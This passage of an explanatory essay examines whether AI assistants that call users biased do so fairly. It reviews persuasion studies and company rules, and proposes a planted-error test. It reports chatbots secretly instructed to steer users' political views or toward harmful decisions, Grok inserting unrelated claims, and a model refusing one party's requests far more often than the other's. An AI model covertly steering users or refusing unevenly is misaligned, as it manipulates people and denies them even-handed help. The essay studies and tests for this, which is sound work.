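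So far, little evidence suggests that knowing a person makes an AI much more persuasive. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in Britain argued about politics with 19 models. Tailoring the arguments to people's attitudes and demographics did little to persuade them, while including more facts helped. But a year of private conversations contains far more than a demographic profile, so the experiment doesn't show how much more persuasive memory could make an AI.

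Memory may instead make an assistant too agreeable. Thaler and Wang (2026), in *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, have registered a trial in which 1,000 people discuss the US president's policies with an AI interviewer and then predict whether his approval ratings will rise. Some get help from an AI that can read their interview, some from an AI that can't, and some get no help. Thaler and Wang expect the predictions of the AI that can read the interview to lean towards what each person already thinks. The registration doesn't report any results.

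If they are right, Dana's assistant would be slow to notice her biases and quick to notice Sam's. She might also count her own opinion twice. Her study of the plant took her from 50% to 80%, assuming her judgement was sound. If the assistant merely repeats her conclusion and she treats it as a second judge as reliable as herself, she will go to 94% without learning anything new.

### One model and many listeners

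Dana's friends lean different ways, so their remarks about bias will partly cancel out across the town. One model's remarks won't cancel out if it leans one way. Suppose 3,000 opponents and 3,000 supporters of the plant discuss the vote with the same assistant, and being told they're biased makes 2 in every 100 people switch sides. If the assistant tells only opponents that they're biased, 60 people switch and the margin moves by 120 votes. If it tells both groups, 60 people switch each way and the margin stays the same.

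An assistant's mistakes multiply in the same way. In the earlier example, two-thirds of the opponents who had seen the pictures from Fukushima would have opposed the plant anyway. A friend who wrongly blames the pictures for someone's opposition misjudges one person, but an assistant that told 3,000 such opponents the pictures were the reason would misjudge 2,000 of them.

A company could realistically slant a popular chatbot's answers. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. These insertions were crude enough for people to notice. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a test of a subtler method on 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota.

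The researchers built a chatbot and gave people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other groups used an ordinary version. At the end, one of those groups had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

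| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in an imagined ballot | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The stealth version was weak partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in that group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news page and suggested economic topics to everyone, which raised the share to 60%. If the secret instructions had no effect on the other 40%, the average effect on people who did see a mention was about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the overt effect. A passing comment evidently has less effect than a whole conversation. The comparison also somewhat favors the overt conversation,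 because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the stealth group had last seen a mention weeks earlier.

This is reassuring about residents who never discuss the plant with an assistant, but less so about Dana, who removed the main obstacle by raising the vote herself. A slant can work once people are discussing the subject. Velez and colleagues also paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, and instructed it to describe social media more favorably to some of them. Those people's attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

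None of these conversations was designed to tell people they were biased, and one sentence about Fukushima probably has less effect than a full argument. But a small effect can decide a close local vote. The one-point shift in the imagined ballot is uncertain, with a range from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one.

### When the operator gains

Dana may not know who operates an assistant or what the operator stands to gain. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) studied this in shopping by having 2,012 people each choose a book under one of several conditions. Only 399 of them reported noticing any bias.

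When the researchers explained the experiment afterwards, the share of people who kept the book they had chosen fell by only 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the condition. Some may have kept the book because they liked it, but the result suggests that Dana should learn who runs the assistant before it comments on her reasoning. Once she has changed her mind, she may no longer examine why.

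If she knows the company wants the plant, she can ask the assistant which biases might affect supporters and treat an evasive answer as a warning.

### Warnings about the speaker

Some researchers have tried to protect people by pointing out the AI's tactics rather than the person's biases. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked an AI for advice on subjects such as managing money. The AI secretly steered everyone towards a harmful conclusion, for instance by encouraging risky decisions. After the AI's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. They then saw tags on replies that applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and could open a tag to see the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

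People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the AI's aim without the warnings, and 3.3 points with them. People who saw the warnings also trusted the AI's intentions less, rating them 3.51 out of 7 instead of 5.02. But only 4.6% of their messages challenged its motives, while 28.4% disputed what it had said and 40.5% didn't resist at all.

The tags were accurate because Smith and colleagues had the AI write down its intended tactic before each reply and took the labels from that plan. No such plan would be available in ordinary use. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. This is a reason to doubt that an assistant could name Dana's bias from a message or two. It has no written record of her reasoning, and a bias is harder to see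 in a sentence than flattery is.

The experiment also tested only a manipulative AI, so we can't tell from the results whether mistakenly tagging good advice would have made people distrust it just as much.

A much simpler warning helps too. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 participants that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively to favour one side. An AI then tried to change their views on a political topic. On average, the warning cut the change by 48.1%. Another way of averaging the same experiments puts the reduction closer to a quarter (2.06 points, compared with a change of 8.42 points without a warning). Also telling participants which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference.

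This result is compatible with *Just the Facts*, where conspiracy believers who knew that the AI would try to persuade them still changed their minds almost as much as others. That experiment could have missed a reduction in persuasion of about half. People may also respond to warnings differently when arguing about facts than when weighing political values.

A warning of this kind suits the company's assistant, because selective presentation is what makes its remarks misleading. But such a warning can also make people less likely to accept the truth. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, under instructions not to invent evidence. It was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased, although it was defending the view that most academic economists hold. Calling an AI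 biased, like calling Dana biased, lowers trust in the speaker without showing whether the speaker is right. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, and they say researchers still need to test how such warnings affect persuasion that helps people.

### Assistants that name the user's own bias

All these warnings concern the AI's tactics. No published randomised trial appears to have tested whether people judge a question better after an assistant names a bias behind an opinion they are defending. Evidence from two related areas gives some idea of what such a trial might find.

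One example is the mental health tool described in *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction* (2023), which is for people who want to examine a distressing thought. A language model suggests "thinking traps" that the thought may be falling into, such as catastrophising, which means imagining the worst case. The person then writes a more balanced version of the thought. The suggestion is tentative, and the person has come for help with their own thinking and can use the label to revise the thought.

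Dana didn't ask for any of this, and the labels would work poorly in her case. Another of the tool's traps is "fortune telling", or trying to predict the future. Anyone voting on a power plant has to do that, so the label would fit Sam as well as Dana, and neither would learn anything from it.

The other evidence comes from *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a study by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation. In the study, 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States answered questions that tend to bring out well-known biases. Some had no help, some could consult a chatbot, some had to consult it, and some had to consult a version that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers.

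The chatbot's advice often helped. In one question, a club has paid for a hotel room and then hears of a better one that is free. Without help, people were 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel when the non-refundable payment was large than when it was small. Among those who had to consult the chatbot, the gap was 16 points. In a question about a taxi driver, one unlucky journey made people 32 points more likely to abandon the better route, and the chatbot cut that to 10 points. A version of the chatbot that encouraged reflection did not significantly reduce the gap in the hotel question.

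The chatbot also discussed which option was better, so these results don't show that naming a bias helps. For example, when people had to guess how many babies are born in the United States each day after seeing an irrelevant number, the chatbot could help them find the right answer. It's also unclear whether the benefit lasted, because the groups did about equally well on later questions they answered without help. Many people dropped out of the groups that had to use the chatbot, so those who stayed may have been more patient. Only 70% of those who had to consult the standard version finished, compared with 94% of those who got no help.

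In one question, people chose between a cheap magazine subscription and an expensive one. Half also saw a decoy that cost as much as the expensive option but offered less, which can make the expensive option look like a bargain. Consulting the chatbot increased the decoy's effect. BIT found that without the decoy, the chatbot could describe the choice as "price anchoring", as if the expensive subscription were there to distort people's judgement. BIT considers this a misuse of the term and thinks it pushed people towards the cheap option. When the decoy was present, the chatbot could recognise it and then recommend the expensive option anyway.

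BIT isn't certain that this explains the result. If it does, an AI changed what people chose by associating an ordinary price with the wrong bias. The chatbot was given the whole problem in a textbook format, whereas an assistant judging Dana has only a few sentences and no correct answer to check against.

A proper trial could use questions with known answers and randomly give people a correct bias label, an incorrect one, or the same evidence with no label.

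### What the written rules allow

AI companies publish rules on how their models may influence people. Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which the company uses to train its Claude models, Claude may change minds with evidence and sound arguments, but may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reasoning. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. On contested political questions, Claude should normally give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself.

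Under these rules, Claude could tell Dana that vivid accidents tend to make people overestimate danger, especially if she had asked it to check her letter to the newspaper. Commenting unprompted on the psychology of one side would fit poorly with its default of balance. A company that builds a product on Claude can change many defaults, so the plant's owner could probably have it argue openly for the plant. The owner could not have Claude manipulate users against their own interests, and a hidden policy of labelling only opponents as biased would fail the disclosure test, much as it fails Breakey's sunlight test.

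That test works best when the model can recognize how it is influencing someone. If training had left a model detecting fear more readily than wishful thinking, it might label opponents as biased more often than supporters, even without instructions to. It could honestly disclose all the influence it detected in each conversation, and the pattern would remain.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, deals with omission more directly. In its 2025 versions, the assistant must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether through psychological manipulation, selective emphasis or leaving out viewpoints. Businesses that use the model may limit the topics it discusses but should not tell it to give up its objectivity. The plant's owner could therefore restrict the assistant to questions about the reactor, but could not have it discuss only opponents' biases. An accurate, even-handed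 remark to Dana would be acceptable.

Neither document binds a company that runs somebody else's model, and Dana can't enforce either of them. The law reaches further in one respect and less far in another. If her town were in the European Union, Article 5 of the AI Act would apply to any company's assistant. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when several further conditions hold:

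- the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision;
- it leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made; and
- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies even if the company did not intend this effect, because it covers techniques that have the effect as well as those that aim at it. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 still allow persuasion that is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy.

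An even-handed remark about availability bias would be legal. The company's hidden selection might count as deceptive, and it could easily change Dana's vote, but a regulator would also have to show that significant harm was likely. That would be difficult if the plant was reasonably safe, even if the company had won the vote unfairly. The online shop that calls Dana's wish to cancel her coffee a bias would probably also escape Article 5, since a few more months of coffee cost her little. European consumer law, which forbids misleading omissions and aggressive selling, fits that case better.

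Whichever rule applies, one conversation is poor evidence of a breach. An investigator would need the company's instructions to its assistant, or enough of the assistant's conversations with both opponents and supporters to compare them.

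## How to test whether an assistant flags biases fairly on all sides

An investigator who can't get the company's instructions or its users' conversations can write to the assistant as an opponent of the plant and again as a supporter, then compare the replies. Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political bias along these lines in late 2025. The tests show how to compare two sides, but neither company designed its test to find out whether a model is fair when it tells people they are biased.

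### What the companies measure

Anthropic's test uses paired prompts, two requests that differ only in the side they take. One might ask the model to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other for the Republicans'. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. A grader model scores whether both requests got equally detailed and well-supported help (even-handedness), whether the replies acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused.

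Even-handedness scores ranged from 66% for Meta's Llama 4 to 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Anthropic's own two models at 94% and 95%. The ranking depends on the measure, since a model can treat two sides equally by being equally one-sided with each. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 34% of its replies, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.1.

Scores for newer Claude models are higher. Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported 98.3% for that model, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, with both tested without the standing instructions that a company puts before a conversation. The improvement came from requests for funny political stories and requests to persuade the user.

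In October, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for three models in its 5.5 series, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site. The site also tested two of the models on 36 pairs of its own mirror prompts. AI judges from outside Anthropic rated each model even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs, but with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from 82% to 100%.

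OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, with five versions of the question for each, from strongly worded liberal to strongly worded conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers on five kinds of bias: giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, amplifying the user's slant, refusing without good reason, and "user invalidation". OpenAI defines invalidation as language that dismisses the user's viewpoint in political or ideological terms, beyond disagreement about facts, such as putting the user's words in scare quotes.

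Invalidation was rare. When the models showed bias, they mostly gave opinions, covered one side more fully or amplified the user's slant. Strongly worded liberal questions reduced their objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) refers to this evaluation but gives no newer scores.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show any sign of political bias. That estimate covers all responses, including those about nonpolitical subjects such as recipes and spreadsheets. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues. If a similar share of ChatGPT's responses is political, and nearly all the bias appears in those responses, then fewer than about 1 in 600 political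 responses show bias.

### Why a high score doesn't settle the matter

Most of Anthropic's prompts ask the model to write, argue or explain something, so they contain no user reasoning for the model to criticise. An assistant could score 100% on them and still tell Dana she shows availability bias as soon as she mentions her vote.

OpenAI's invalidation category comes closer, but the grader might not count "That is availability bias" because it dismisses Dana's view in psychological rather than political terms. If the grader did count it, it would penalise a correct remark as much as a mistaken one. Neither company recorded whether the user had made a reasoning error, so neither can tell whether a warning about bias was correct.

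The best available measure of accuracy comes from a browser extension for news articles and social media posts, described in *Vigil* (Kang, Noels and De Bie, 2026). It underlines "cognitive bias triggers", meaning wording likely to set off a bias in the reader. Repetition, for example, can make a claim seem truer. The researchers knew of no collection of texts labelled with such triggers, so they used 75 news articles in which people had marked 14 propaganda techniques, and matched each technique to the bias it exploits.

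An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of the tool's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct labels that it finds. GPT-4o scored 0.581 with a simple prompt. The version that users get also has to quote the passage and explain the label, and it scored 0.533, with a precision of 0.626, which implies a recall of about 0.46. So more than a third of the techniques it reported in an article were ones that people had not marked there, and it missed more than half of the techniques they had marked.

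GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. But detecting triggers also differs from judging Dana. A trigger is something in a text that may mislead its readers, whereas the claim about Dana is that she was misled herself. She could describe Fukushima in frightening words and still have estimated the risk carefully, so a detector that looks for emotional language might flag her for her tone.

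Even experts don't fully agree on such labels. For another feature of Vigil, which detects moralising language, agreement was 0.70 among the experts and 0.58 between the model and human annotators, where 1 is perfect.

### Writing messages with a planted error

In a fair test of bias claims, the tester needs to know whether the reasoning in each message is sound. The simplest way to ensure this is to write the messages and plant an error in half of them. The error should be visible in the message itself, so that nobody has to guess what the writer was thinking.

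The double standard that Dana applied to five reports in an earlier example works equally well in reverse.

| | Against the plant | For the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Rejects three reassuring reports because the builder paid for them, but trusts two alarming ones that a campaign against the plant paid for | Rejects three alarming reports because a campaign against the plant paid for them, but trusts two reassuring ones that the builder paid for |
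| Sound | Gives all five reports less weight because interested parties paid for them, and relies on an independent inspection that found faults | Gives all five reports less weight because interested parties paid for them, and relies on an independent inspection that found none |

The test messages from both sides should contain the same error. If Dana's messages showed availability bias and Sam's showed optimism bias, the assistant might flag Dana more often only because the research on availability bias is stronger. The messages should also match in length, tone and number of reports. Opponents and supporters of the plant should then read the well-reasoned messages, and the tester should drop any that either group considers badly reasoned.

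A version about a politically neutral topic, such as a choice between two boilers, also gives the tester a useful baseline. Suppose the assistant flags well-reasoned messages 10% of the time when they are about boilers, 10% when they support the plant and 30% when they oppose it. The tester then knows that the gap comes from harshness toward opponents rather than leniency toward supporters.

For every reply, the tester records four things:

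- whether it attributes the person's view to a bias, in whatever words;
- how strongly, from "you may want to check this" to "you are biased";
- on what grounds, which might be the planted error, something else in the message, or only the position the person holds; and
- whether it goes on to steer the person towards a conclusion.

A flag on a flawed message counts as correct only if it identifies the planted error. If Dana's mistake was a double standard about funding, and the assistant tells her that Fukushima has frightened her, the flag is incorrect even though her message did contain an error.

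The last item matters because a correct flag can lead into a bad argument. If a reply points out Dana's double standard and then concludes that the plant is safe, the conclusion doesn't follow. Replies can also steer people less openly, for example by adding three facts in favour of the plant after every flag on an opponent, but no facts against it after flags on supporters.

The tester should send each message in two forms, one in which the user only mentions the vote and one in which the user asks the assistant to check the reasoning. A model trained not to push people to challenge their views, as some Claude models are, may point out biases only when asked. It would then get a perfect score on the first form, but the tester would learn nothing about how it judges the two sides.

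A test needs several replies to each message, because the same model can answer the same message differently. When The Stochastic Parrot repeated one of its paired requests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused the Republican version in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. At those rates, a tester who tried each version once would have a 63% chance of seeing the model refuse only the Republican version.

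### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a tester sends 100 flawed and 100 sound messages from each side. These figures are made up to show the method.

| | Flawed messages flagged | Sound messages flagged | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side A | 80 | 30 | 150 |
| Side B | 50 | 10 | 140 |

The assistant makes different mistakes on each side. It wrongly flags 30 careful people on side A and only 10 on side B, and it overlooks 20 real errors on side A and 50 on side B. A tester who looked only at accuracy would miss this difference. The assistant would seem to serve side A slightly better, since it judges 75% of side A's messages correctly and 70% of side B's.

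Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates two possible reasons for this. Suppose the assistant scores each message for how biased it looks. The scores of sound messages form one bell curve, and those of flawed messages form another, centred on a higher score. The assistant flags any message that scores above a threshold.

The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well the assistant tells flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, and it is 0 if the assistant can't tell them apart. The other measure, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks. It is negative if the assistant flags people readily and positive if it is reluctant to.

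To calculate them, the tester converts each share of flagged messages into a position on the bell curve, written z:

d′ = z(flawed messages flagged) − z(sound messages flagged)

c = −½ × [z(flawed messages flagged) + z(sound messages flagged)]

For side A, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524. For side B, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is −1.282.

| | d′: how well it tells flawed from sound | c: how reluctant it is to flag |
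|---|---|---|
| Side A | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Side B | 1.28 | 0.64 |

The assistant spots errors about equally well on both sides, but it needs much less evidence to call someone biased on side A than on side B. If it used side A's threshold for side B, it would flag about 79 of side B's flawed messages and 31 of its sound ones, almost the same as for side A.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 0.80 difference between the thresholds, which is more than five times its standard error of about 0.14. The 0.08 difference in d′ could be due to chance, since it is well within its standard error of 0.29. Smaller differences take more messages to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false alarm rates of 15% on one side and 10% on the other, a tester would need nearly 700 sound messages from each side.

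The figures can't show why the thresholds appear to differ. The assistant may demand less evidence from side A, or it may apply one threshold to everybody but score all of side A's messages higher, perhaps because they contain more words about fear. Either would produce these numbers and be equally unfair to careful people on side A, but the company would need to know the cause to fix it. The tester could find out by rewriting side A's messages in calmer words and side B's to express fear of blackouts, then checking whether the gap closes.

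People who see a bias claim as honest help should worry most about side B, where half of those who made an error never heard about it, while people who see it as possible manipulation should worry more about side A. Anyone who hears the assistant discuss both sides could also be misled as Lena was.

### If one side really does reason worse

Someone might object that a fair assistant needn't flag both sides equally often. If opponents of the plant make more mistakes than supporters, the assistant should flag opponents more, and equalizing the counts would require it to invent errors by supporters or ignore errors by opponents.

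The objection is right that unequal flag totals don't prove unfairness. Suppose an assistant flags 80% of flawed messages and 10% of sound ones, whoever wrote them, and that 40% of side A's messages are flawed but 20% of side B's are. It will flag 38% of side A's messages and 24% of side B's, even though it treats both sides alike. Equal totals can also hide unfairness. If 10% of side A's messages were flawed and 62.5% of side B's were, the lopsided assistant in the worked example would flag 35% of each side's messages.

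The tester can plant errors in the test messages, with half of the flawed messages on each side. A difference in flags then can't come from a difference in how well the two sides reason. Because the tester decides how many messages are flawed, the test can't show how many flags each side should get in ordinary use, which depends on how often real people on that side make mistakes.

The test also depends on what the tester counts as an error. A tester who supports the plant may think first of the mistakes that opponents make. One remedy is to ask each side which errors it most often sees in the other, then write a version of each error for both sides. The method works only for questions on which careful people can disagree. Nobody could write 100 well-reasoned messages for a flat earth, so an assistant could flag flat-earthers more often and still be fair.

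It is harder to decide whether the assistant may take a group's record into account. If it really did see more errors from side A, a lower threshold for that side would make it right more often. With a d′ of 1.3, and errors in 40% of side A's messages and 20% of side B's, the most accurate thresholds would be about 0.31 for side A and 1.07 for side B. These are about 0.75 apart, nearly as much as in the worked example, so a gap of that size can arise without hostility to side A.

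But then other opponents' carelessness would make the assistant more likely to tell a careful opponent of the plant that she is biased. The assistant can see her reasoning and ask for more, so it has little need to judge her by the people who agree with her. It also probably doesn't know how often either side errs, and may be relying on a stereotype. Equal false alarm rates therefore seem a better standard here than the highest possible accuracy.

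An assistant that meets that standard can still be less reliable when it flags one side than the other. In the example with 40% and 20%, the assistant with equal false alarm rates would be right in 84% of its flags on side A but only 67% on side B, because side B has fewer errors to find. A supporter of the plant would therefore have more reason to doubt a flag than an opponent would. If the sides differ in how often they err, an assistant that makes any false alarms can't equalise both its error rates and the reliability of its flags.

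### Who grades the replies

In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded both its own replies and its competitors'. To check those grades, Anthropic had other models grade a sample of the same pairs of replies. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. In a similar evaluation, human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

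High agreement between graders means less when almost every pair passes. Two graders who each called 90% of pairs even-handed at random would agree 82% of the time. Many models learn from similar text, so they could also agree because they share a blind spot.

Anthropic found that GPT-5, when used as a grader, sometimes passed a pair of replies in which one made a proper case and the other said only that the issue is complex and people differ. Claude graded such pairs as failures. A grader like GPT-5 might likewise pass an assistant that examined Sam's reasoning in detail but told Dana only that everyone has biases.

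Planted errors make grading easier because the grader only has to check whether a reply mentions the double standard about funding, instead of deciding whether two essays are equally good. If Claude tends to overlook that error in messages from supporters, it might also overlook the missing flag when grading, but the tester's list of planted errors will show the omission. It is still sensible to use a grader from another company, hide which side each message came from where possible, and have people check a few hundred replies.

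Grading how strongly a reply is worded will be less reliable than grading which side it favours. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) used a model to sort texts into those that were only for something, mostly for it, neutral, mostly against it, only against it, or refusals. The best classifier had an average F1 of 0.77 across these categories. Merging "only" with "mostly" raised this to 0.88, and the classifier almost never mistook a text in favour for one against. A tester should therefore use just two or three levels of strength.

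Another option is to ask users. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors had people judge the slant of answers from popular models. The users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant, and a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral. User ratings are a good measure of whether people trust an assistant, but they don't reliably show whether its bias claims are correct, because an assistant could improve its ratings by never mentioning anyone's mistakes.

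### Realistic messages and long conversations

Messages that a tester invents may not resemble what people write. For IssueBench, Röttger and colleagues started with 1.77 million real messages to chatbots, from five existing collections. From these they took 212 political issues and 3,916 ways of asking for help with writing, keeping the original spelling mistakes, such as a request for a "poeem". They worded each issue neutrally, positively and negatively, then combined every version with every request to make 2.49 million prompts.

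A tester could do the same with messages in which people explain how they plan to vote. Those messages would probably be more common for a vote like Dana's than for a presidential election. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that most people asked Claude for information, but that they were much more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding when the vote was on a ballot measure or judicial race. A realistic set of messages should therefore include some from people who are undecided or ask for a recommendation, as well as some from people who have made up their minds.

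Tests should also continue past the first reply. Anthropic's paired prompts test one answer to one short message, and scores from such tests can be a poor guide to behavior in longer conversations. In Anthropic's test of election-related requests, Mythos 5.1 responded acceptably to 99.67% of single harmful requests but in only 90% of longer test conversations. The longer conversations were deliberately difficult and had their own standard of success, so length may not explain the whole difference.

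Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a conversation. Suppose Dana sends ten well-reasoned messages, and the assistant is equally likely to wrongly flag each one as biased. If the chance is 10% per message, there is a 65% chance that it flags at least one. At 30% per message, that rises to 97%. The real figures could be lower, because an assistant that finds one of her messages sound will probably find the next one sound too. They could also be higher, because it may keep looking for a bias it has already mentioned.

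A longer test can also show what the assistant does when someone disagrees with it. In one version, Dana could reply to a mistaken flag by explaining that she discounted all five reports equally. A good assistant would withdraw the claim. In another, she could just say that she disagrees and wants to talk about the reactor, and the tester would count how many times the assistant brings up her bias again. Sam's script should give him the same replies at the same points.

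### Whether the flags follow the model's own politics

A model that leans towards one answer might treat disagreement with that answer as a sign of bias, as people often do.

Studies of how far models lean politically reach different results, partly because they measure it differently. Röttger and colleagues gave neutrally worded writing tasks to eight models that were current in November 2024. On 180 of the 212 issues, GPT-4o-mini took the same position in at least half of its texts, and on 111 of those 180 the position was for or against rather than neutral. On a subset of 20 issues, all eight models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters.

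Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The models tended to vote like centre-left parties and were clearly biased against right-wing conservative parties. But most of the models were small or old, and they could answer only "for" or "against" or, on the Spanish motions, abstain. Forced answers like these often differ from what the same model writes when it can answer freely.

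Newer models appear closer to the centre, at least in Sweden. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports a study in which six models wrote about 148,000 texts on 107 issues before the Swedish election. Most were near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no party. Grok was the exception and differed clearly on migration, crime and gender. By contrast, *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026), an American news story, describes six chatbots, some of which showed clearer partisan slants than others.

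A model's position on each topic matters more than its overall lean. A model could be left of centre on most things but favour nuclear power, and so might be harsher on an opponent of nuclear power than on a supporter. A tester could measure the model's position on, say, 100 topics with neutral writing tasks, run the planted-error test on the same topics, and see whether the model flags biases more readily in people whose views are further from its own.

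If an assistant flags biases more often on one side, the messages with sound reasoning are the most revealing. They argue equally well for each side's conclusion, so an assistant that flags more of the ones it disagrees with is judging the conclusion. The tester could also add "I'm a Republican" or "I'm a Democrat" to a message and change nothing else. A different reply would show that the label affected how the assistant judged the reasoning.

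Knowing whether a model leans towards one side of an issue isn't enough to tell whether it flags biases fairly. For example, a model may favour nuclear power and still accurately judge the reasoning of people who oppose it.

### Whether the flags help people on both sides

An assistant could pass all these tests without helping anyone reason better, because the tests cover only what it writes. Measuring its effect on people's reasoning requires an experiment with real people on both sides of a question.

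One measure is calibration, or how well a person's confidence matches how often they are right. About 70% of the statements that a well-calibrated person considers 70% likely are true. The test needs questions with known answers, such as how many reactors of a certain type have had a serious accident. It should include some questions that opponents of nuclear power tend to get wrong and some that supporters do.

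The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between someone's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Suppose Dana is 80% sure of each of several statements, of which 60% are true. Her average score is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28. If a remark about bias lowers her confidence to 60%, her score improves to 0.24. If it lowers her confidence to 40%, she has overcorrected and her score is back to 0.28.

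The experiment can follow the trial of bias labels proposed earlier, with an extra group that gets neither a label nor evidence. It should include people who already reasoned well, since they are the ones a false alarm can harm. The tester should then compare the results for each side, because an average improvement could hide that supporters became better calibrated while opponents only became less confident.

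Testers should also measure whether people accept the assistant's description of their reasoning. Anthropic sets a similar standard for political opinions, which is that Claude should be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise. The tester would learn little from just asking Dana whether she agrees, for the reasons given earlier.

A better method is to show her two descriptions, one the assistant wrote about her and one it wrote about another opponent of the plant, and ask which is hers. Both should be about equally critical, so that she can't choose the kinder one. If opponents pick the right description only about half the time, which is no better than guessing, the assistant is probably describing opponents in general. If supporters can recognise their own descriptions and opponents can't, the assistant is reading one side's reasoning more closely than the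 other's.
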